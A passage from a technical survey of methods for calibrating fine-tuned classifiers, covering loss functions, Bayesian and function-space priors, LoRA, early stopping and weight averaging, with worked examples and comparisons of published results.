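| Loss | Memorised image | Prediction right 90% of the time |
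|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no limit below 1 | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing | 0.967 | 0.87 |
| Entropy regularisation | 0.9999 | 0.87 |
| Label smoothing and entropy regularisation | 0.949 | 0.84 |
| Focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ | no limit below 1 | 0.61 |

Entropy regularisation barely limits confidence on memorised images, since the loss keeps falling until the true class's logit is about 10 above the others. Combining it with label smoothing lowers confidence in both columns more than either method does alone. Focal loss sets no limit on confidence for memorised images, but it slows the growth of their logits because the factor $(1 - p_y)^3$ shrinks the loss a thousandfold at a confidence of 0.9. On ambiguous images, focal loss pushes confidence far below accuracy, which may be why it sometimes leaves networks underconfident.

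These calculations fit what Roschewitz and colleagues found for fine-tuned foundation models without post-hoc correction. Combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation did best under shift on six tasks, but on three of those it worsened calibration on ordinary images. Neither loss depends on whether an image is unfamiliar, so the combination lowers confidence on familiar images too.

The same trade-off appeared in ensembles. Without post-hoc correction, ensembles of three networks trained with the combined loss had lower ECE and Brier scores under shift than cross-entropy ensembles on all eight tasks. On unshifted images, their ECE was often higher, for example on mammograms and chest X-rays. The choice of loss hardly affected accuracy, so these losses are an option when post-hoc correction is impossible.

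A penalty that differs between images could in principle do more than a temperature. *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction* uses a large pretrained network to estimate how difficult each training image is. It fits one normal distribution to the features of each class and another to the features of all images. An image counts as difficult if it is far from its own class relative to its distance from images in general. The entropy penalty depends on this difficulty, so training pushes the classifier less towards certainty on odd or mislabelled images. For a ResNet-34 on ImageNet, this lowered ECE by 3.7 points and raised accuracy by 0.55 points. The pretrained network is used only to estimate difficulty, so the result is weak evidence about networks that are themselves fine-tuned.

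### The Socrates loss and its "unknown" class

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues give the network an extra output for "unknown". If $p_u$ is its probability, the Socrates loss for one image is

$$\ell = -(1 - p_y)^\gamma \left[\, t \log p_y + b\,(1 - t) \log p_u \right].$$

The factor in front comes from focal loss. The target $t$ starts at 1 and in each epoch becomes $m t + (1 - m)\, p_y$, where $m$ is slightly below 1, so it falls when the network keeps assigning a low probability to an image's true class. The penalty $b$ is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability $p_u$ of "unknown", or zero if $p_u$ is higher.

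Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.60, the strongest wrong class 0.25 and "unknown" 0.05. With $m = 0.9$, the target drops from 1 to 0.96, and $b$ is 0.20. The "unknown" term then has a weight of $0.20 \times 0.04 = 0.008$. If the probabilities stay the same for many epochs, $t$ approaches 0.60 and the weight rises to 0.08. The loss thus addresses overconfidence caused by easy images, which keep enlarging the logits, and by difficult ones, which the network would otherwise memorise.

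On the ViT fine-tuned for CIFAR-100, the loss worked reliably but not best. These are the results over five runs, in percent:

| Loss | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates | 91.8 ± 0.1 | 5.3 ± 0.1 |
| CCL-SC | 92.5 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Self-adaptive training | 71.3 ± 19.0 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |
| Focal, fixed $\gamma$ | 69.1 ± 20.7 | 6.6 ± 1.2 |
| Focal, varying $\gamma$ | 77.2 ± 18.7 | 1.7 ± 0.4 |
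| Brier score as loss | 58.6 ± 22.0 | 7.1 ± 3.3 |
| Meta-calibration | 62.5 ± 26.9 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |

Partway through training, CCL-SC adds a contrastive loss that draws together the features of images from the same class and separates those of different classes. Its ECE was 0.64%, about an eighth of the Socrates loss's, and its accuracy was slightly higher. Like cross-entropy, the other five losses failed in some runs, so their low ECEs do not indicate usable classifiers.

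The network trained with the Socrates loss was underconfident. If underconfidence accounts for its whole ECE, its mean confidence was about 86.5%. The extra "unknown" class may partly explain the underconfidence, since any probability assigned to it is unavailable to the real classes. Vector scaling lowered the network's ECE to 1.8%, still higher than that of uncorrected CCL-SC, and reduced its accuracy by 0.4 points.

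Temperature scaling raised the same network's ECE to 11.7%. The network misclassified only about 8% of the images, so overconfidence alone could not produce an ECE above about 8%. The fitted temperature must have lowered confidence that was already too low. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling does not suit underconfident networks, but a temperature below 1 would have raised the network's confidence toward its accuracy.

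When the networks were trained from scratch, the order of the two best losses was reversed. The figures are ECE on CIFAR-100, in percent:

| Network | Socrates | CCL-SC | Cross-entropy with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, from scratch | 3.5 | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-110, from scratch | 2.9 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| ViT, from scratch | 4.1 | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 5.3 | 0.6 | 7.6 |

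A plausible explanation is that the Socrates loss lowers confidence by an amount that suits an overfitted network but is too much for a well-pretrained one. Results from training from scratch are therefore a poor guide to choosing a loss for fine-tuning.

For the three networks trained from scratch, cross-entropy with temperature scaling matched or beat the Socrates loss. The Socrates loss also needs values for $\gamma$ and $m$. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tried four of each but used published settings for the rival methods where these existed, which may have favoured their own loss. The last row does not allow a fair comparison with temperature scaling, because cross-entropy failed in some runs and the temperature fit was suspect.

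Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues also argue that post-hoc methods are incompatible with transfer learning, because calibration has to be in the weights before they pass to a new task. This argument is weak against temperature scaling, because the temperature can be put in the weights. Dividing the final layer's weights and biases by $T$ gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by $T$. Fine-tuning on new classes also replaces that layer, along with any calibration it contained.

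### Pretrained weights as a prior

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point. The loss has no term that keeps the weights near those values, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Bayesian transfer learning adds a term to the loss based on the pretrained weights. It uses pretraining as evidence about which weights are plausible, and combines this prior with the evidence from the new images.

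Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, in *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022), use a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $c\,\Sigma$ as the prior for the pretrained layers. Finding the most probable weights $w$ then means minimising

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{1}{2c}\,(w - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (w - \mu),$$

plus ordinary weight decay on the new final layer. To find $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, they continue pretraining for a short time and record the weights along the way. The average of these weights is $\mu$, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary.

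The covariance allows some weights to move more freely than others. Suppose one weight had a variance of 1 during this phase and another had a variance of 0.01. With $c = 1$, moving the first weight by 0.5 adds 0.125 to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds 12.5. The method therefore restricts fine-tuning mainly in directions that mattered for pretraining, which addresses the distortion of pretrained features.

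A prior learned from pretraining helps only if the same directions in weight space matter for the new task. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures. Moving its weights in the directions in which they had varied most during pretraining raised the loss on CIFAR-10 test images much less than moving them in random directions. A prior with the learned covariance also gave better accuracy than one with equal variance in every direction.

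The factor $c$ reflects how closely the two tasks are related. If $c$ is too small, the weights stay close to values that suit only pretraining, and if it is too large, the prior has little effect. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues choose $c$ using held-out images. On CIFAR-10, small values did much more harm than large ones.

#### Averaging over plausible weights

One can use only the most probable weights, or draw several sets of weights from the posterior, the distribution that combines the prior with the training images. Averaging the predictions of these networks lowers confidence where they disagree. Many different classifiers are compatible with a small training set, and a single network represents only one of them. Averaging addresses this cause of overconfidence, but restricting the weights does not.

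Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used a learned prior and averaged the predictions from ten sets of weights. On four image datasets, this Bayesian average was generally more accurate than a single network optimised with the same prior, which in turn was more accurate than standard fine-tuning. The prior helped most with training sets of intermediate size. The Bayesian average also had the best likelihood on test images and was the best calibrated of the methods in reliability diagrams.

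They also found that Bayesian averaging without a pretrained prior was less accurate than standard fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 but had a better test likelihood. They take this as evidence that standard fine-tuning is badly miscalibrated. It probably is, but likelihood penalises a few very confident mistakes heavily. One image with a probability of 0.0001 for its true class adds as much to the loss as 87 images with a probability of 0.9. A higher temperature would reduce such penalties, but the main comparison does not include temperature scaling. The comparison also reports likelihoods instead of ECE, so it is hard to judge how much calibration improved.

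The two versions need very different amounts of computation. Estimating the prior takes about a quarter of a pass through ImageNet, and only once for each pretrained network. Choosing $c$ adds about a seventh to the fine-tuning time. Optimising one network with the prior takes little more computation than usual, but averaging requires running ten networks for every prediction.

It did outperform an ordinary ensemble of ten fine-tuned networks. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues explain that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to end up close together and make similar predictions. Someone who has enough compute for an ensemble may therefore do better starting from several different foundation models, as in the ensembles Roschewitz and colleagues tested.

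### Asking for uncertainty on other images

A prior on weight values restricts confidence only indirectly. In *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead use a prior that gives high probability to weights that produce uncertain predictions on inputs meaningfully different from the training data. They combine this prior with the training data through variational inference, which approximates an intractable posterior with a simpler distribution. They report significant improvements in calibration on image and text classification, and in detecting inputs from unfamiliar classes.

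An earlier method shows in detail how such a prior can work. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, add a set of context images $\hat{x}$ to each training step. If $f_k(\hat{x})$ is the list of logits for class $k$ on these images, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) + \frac{\tau_f}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(\hat{x})^\top M^{-1} f_k(\hat{x}) + \frac{\tau_\theta}{2} \lVert \theta \rVert^2.$$

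The middle term is smallest when all the logits on the context images are zero, which gives every class the same probability. The last term is weight decay. The numbers $\tau_f$ and $\tau_\theta$ set the strength of the two penalties.

The matrix is $M = h(\hat{x})\,h(\hat{x})^\top + I$, where $h(\hat{x})$ contains the pretrained network's features for the context images. This matrix makes the penalty depend on which images resemble each other. Suppose two context images have identical features with a squared length of 4, so that $M$ has 5 on its diagonal and 4 elsewhere. The quadratic form is $2/9$ for logits of 1 and 1, and nine times as large, 2, for logits of 1 and −1. The network may therefore still respond to context images, but the penalty is larger when it gives similar images very different predictions.

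This penalty changes the network's weights, unlike temperature scaling with texture images, so the network can learn to lower its confidence on unfamiliar images while keeping it high on familiar ones.

Rudner and colleagues tested the 2023 method on networks pretrained on ImageNet. The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay. The figures are percentages:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, with prior | ECE, with prior |
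|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 3.2 | 96.2 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50, APTOS (retina) | 83.7 | 12.8 | 83.2 | 11.3 |
| ResNet-50, melanoma | 98.2 | 1.8 | 98.6 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, cassava leaves | 86.5 | 10.9 | 86.5 | 9.0 |

The CIFAR-10 result, which used CIFAR-100 pictures as context images, is a real improvement in calibration because accuracy did not change. The prior also made predictions more useful for detecting photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The area under the detection curve rose from 96.3% to 98.9%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect detection.

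The gains on the three practical tasks are small. If the cassava classifier was overconfident throughout, the prior lowered its mean confidence from about 97% to 95.5%, but good calibration required 86.5%. The low ECE on melanoma is not informative, because fewer than 2% of the pictures show a melanoma. A classifier that always answered "benign" with complete certainty would have about the same accuracy and ECE as ordinary fine-tuning.

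The comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which would probably have removed much more of the error on the retina and cassava images, as it did for Guo and colleagues' bird classifier. The prior also slows training, from 21 to 61 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, and the strength of the penalty needs tuning. The extra time and tuning can be worthwhile if the classifier has to detect unfamiliar images, but they are hard to justify if the only goal is better calibration on ordinary images.

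#### Which context images to use

For networks trained from scratch, the context images that gave the lowest ECE depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ECE was 3.0% without the penalty, 2.1% with CIFAR-100 pictures as context and 1.4% with corrupted training images. On a dataset of clothing pictures, context images from another dataset cut ECE from 3.6% to 1.8%, but corrupted training images raised it to 4.1%.

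The penalty can help more directly when the context images are more like those the classifier will be used on, but people often do not know in advance what those will be. *Function-Space Empirical Bayes Regularisation* (2026) therefore uses a large vision-language model to generate the context images and supply the prior's features. It reports more reliable uncertainty estimates, especially for detecting unfamiliar inputs and when training data are scarce.

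### Updating less of the network

Freezing most of the weights limits the distortion of pretrained features and takes less compute than full fine-tuning, but it does not necessarily prevent overconfidence. If a network produces 768 features and the training set has only 500 images, a linear probe can usually classify all of them correctly. Its logits can then grow just as they do in full fine-tuning, until training stops or weight decay limits their growth.

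Whether linear probing or full fine-tuning is better calibrated depends on the task. In Trivedi and colleagues' experiments, the linear probe was better calibrated on sketches and full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. In both cases, the better-calibrated method was also more accurate.

*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) found no significant difference in calibration between LoRA and full fine-tuning. It compared them on a ViT-Base and a large Swin that classify gender in photographs of faces, and also on language models. The paper still describes LoRA as tending towards overconfidence, because its predictions cluster near 0 and 1. This clustering is not enough to show overconfidence, since a calibrated classifier should also give most images a probability close to 0 or 1 on an easy task with two classes.

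*1LoRA* (2025) tested even smaller updates, including LoRA with matrices of width 1. In its classification experiments, models trained with these updates were slightly better calibrated than fully fine-tuned models, but the paper calls the difference negligible.

Differences are larger in language models, and they go in both directions. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning gave an ECE of 1.8% and a mean confidence of 96%, while LoRA gave an ECE of about 15% and a mean confidence of 76–80%. LoRA therefore probably left the network underconfident, as prompt tuning did in the ViT that Pandey and colleagues adapted. Calibration error was largest, at 29%, for sentences on which human annotators disagreed. These figures come from a single run.

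*HypeLoRA* (2026) found smaller and less consistent differences with a larger RoBERTa. LoRA was better calibrated on two language tasks and full fine-tuning on two others. The number of updated weights is therefore a poor predictor of calibration, and resource use and accuracy are better reasons for choosing LoRA.

#### Training the final layer separately

Another option is to update all the layers, but in stages. *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks* (2024) trains the feature layers and the classification layers separately. This improved the calibration of ViTs and Wide ResNets with little extra computation and without losing accuracy. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.4% with one stage and 91.6% with two.

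The benefit probably comes from the classification layers, where the scale of the logits is easiest to change. A second version, which adds a normal prior on the outputs of the last hidden layer during the classification stage, improved calibration further. Temperature scaling also adjusts the scale without changing the features, so it is the natural alternative to both versions.

### When to stop

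Stopping early limits the growth of the logits, but the best moment depends on whether a correction will follow. Berta and colleagues express the calibration error of a classifier $f$ as the loss that an ideal correction $g$ would remove:

$$\text{calibration error} = \text{Risk}(f) - \min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f)$$

A classifier's expected loss is the sum of its calibration error and its refinement error. The calibration error is the part that the best possible function of the classifier's probabilities would remove, and the refinement error is the part that would remain. During the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their lowest points in different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimised neither.

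They therefore fit a temperature after every epoch and stop where the loss after temperature scaling is lowest. Suppose the validation loss is 0.40 after epoch 5 and 0.43 after epoch 10, but temperature scaling lowers these to 0.38 and 0.33. Ordinary early stopping would keep the network from epoch 5. This rule would keep the one from epoch 10, which separates the classes better and has a higher loss before scaling only because of miscalibration that a temperature can remove. Across several architectures and kinds of data, the rule gave a lower test loss than stopping on the uncorrected loss. It adds little computation because fitting a temperature is fast.

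Lv and colleagues found that prompt-tuned CLIP networks reached their lowest ECE well before training ended. Someone who cannot correct the probabilities afterwards has a reason to stop near that point. If held-out images are available, it makes more sense to keep training as long as refinement improves and then fit the temperature on those images.

The stopping rule assumes that the held-out images resemble those the classifier will be used on. Longer fine-tuning may improve refinement on ordinary images while distorting the features of images from a shifted distribution, and neither the stopping rule nor the temperature would reveal this.

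### Averaging with the original weights

For a network such as CLIP, which can already do the task before fine-tuning, one can also move part of the way back. Weight averaging combines the original weights $w_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $w_1$:

$$w = (1 - a)\, w_0 + a\, w_1, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

Interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights averages the logits exactly if only a linear final layer has changed, and approximately in a deep network if the changes are small. Suppose the original network gives an image the logits 3, 0 and 0, and the fine-tuned one gives 8, 0 and 0. With $a = 0.5$, the averaged logits are 5.5, 0 and 0, and confidence falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%. If the original network instead predicts the second class, with logits of 0, 3 and 0, the averaged logits are 4, 1.5 and 0, and confidence falls to 91%.

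Averaging the two networks' weights lowers confidence more where the networks disagree, which a single temperature cannot do. Like an ensemble, it draws on both networks, but only one network has to run at prediction time. The teacher in CaRot is also a weight average, but it influences the final network only through its soft labels.

The example does not show that averaging always lowers ECE. If the original network is underconfident, or much less accurate on the new task, the average may be underconfident. Choosing the share $a$ requires held-out images, as choosing a temperature does, and the value chosen for accuracy may not be the best for calibration.

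A network pretrained on other classes has no original final layer for the new classes to use in averaging. Researchers can first train a new final layer on the frozen network (a linear probe), then fine-tune the whole network from there and average the fine-tuned network with the linear-probed one.
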